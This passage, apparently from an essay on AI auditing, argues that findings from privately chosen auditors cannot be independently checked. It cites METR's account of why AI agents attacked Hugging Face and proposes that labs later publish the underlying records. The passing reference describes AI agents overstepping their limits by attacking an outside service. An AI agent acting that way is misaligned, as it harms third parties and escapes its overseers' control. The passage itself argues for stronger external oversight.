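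A chosen auditor can ask such questions only within the agreed scope, and usually nobody else can repeat the work. A reader who doubts METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face can't search the 1,300 records for a different explanation or rerun the model. If two auditors disagreed about a redacted graph, the public would have to choose between them largely on reputation.

Labs could publish much of this evidence after a few years, as they could with old training data. Other researchers could then check how the auditors interpreted the agents' messages and the redacted charts of research progress.
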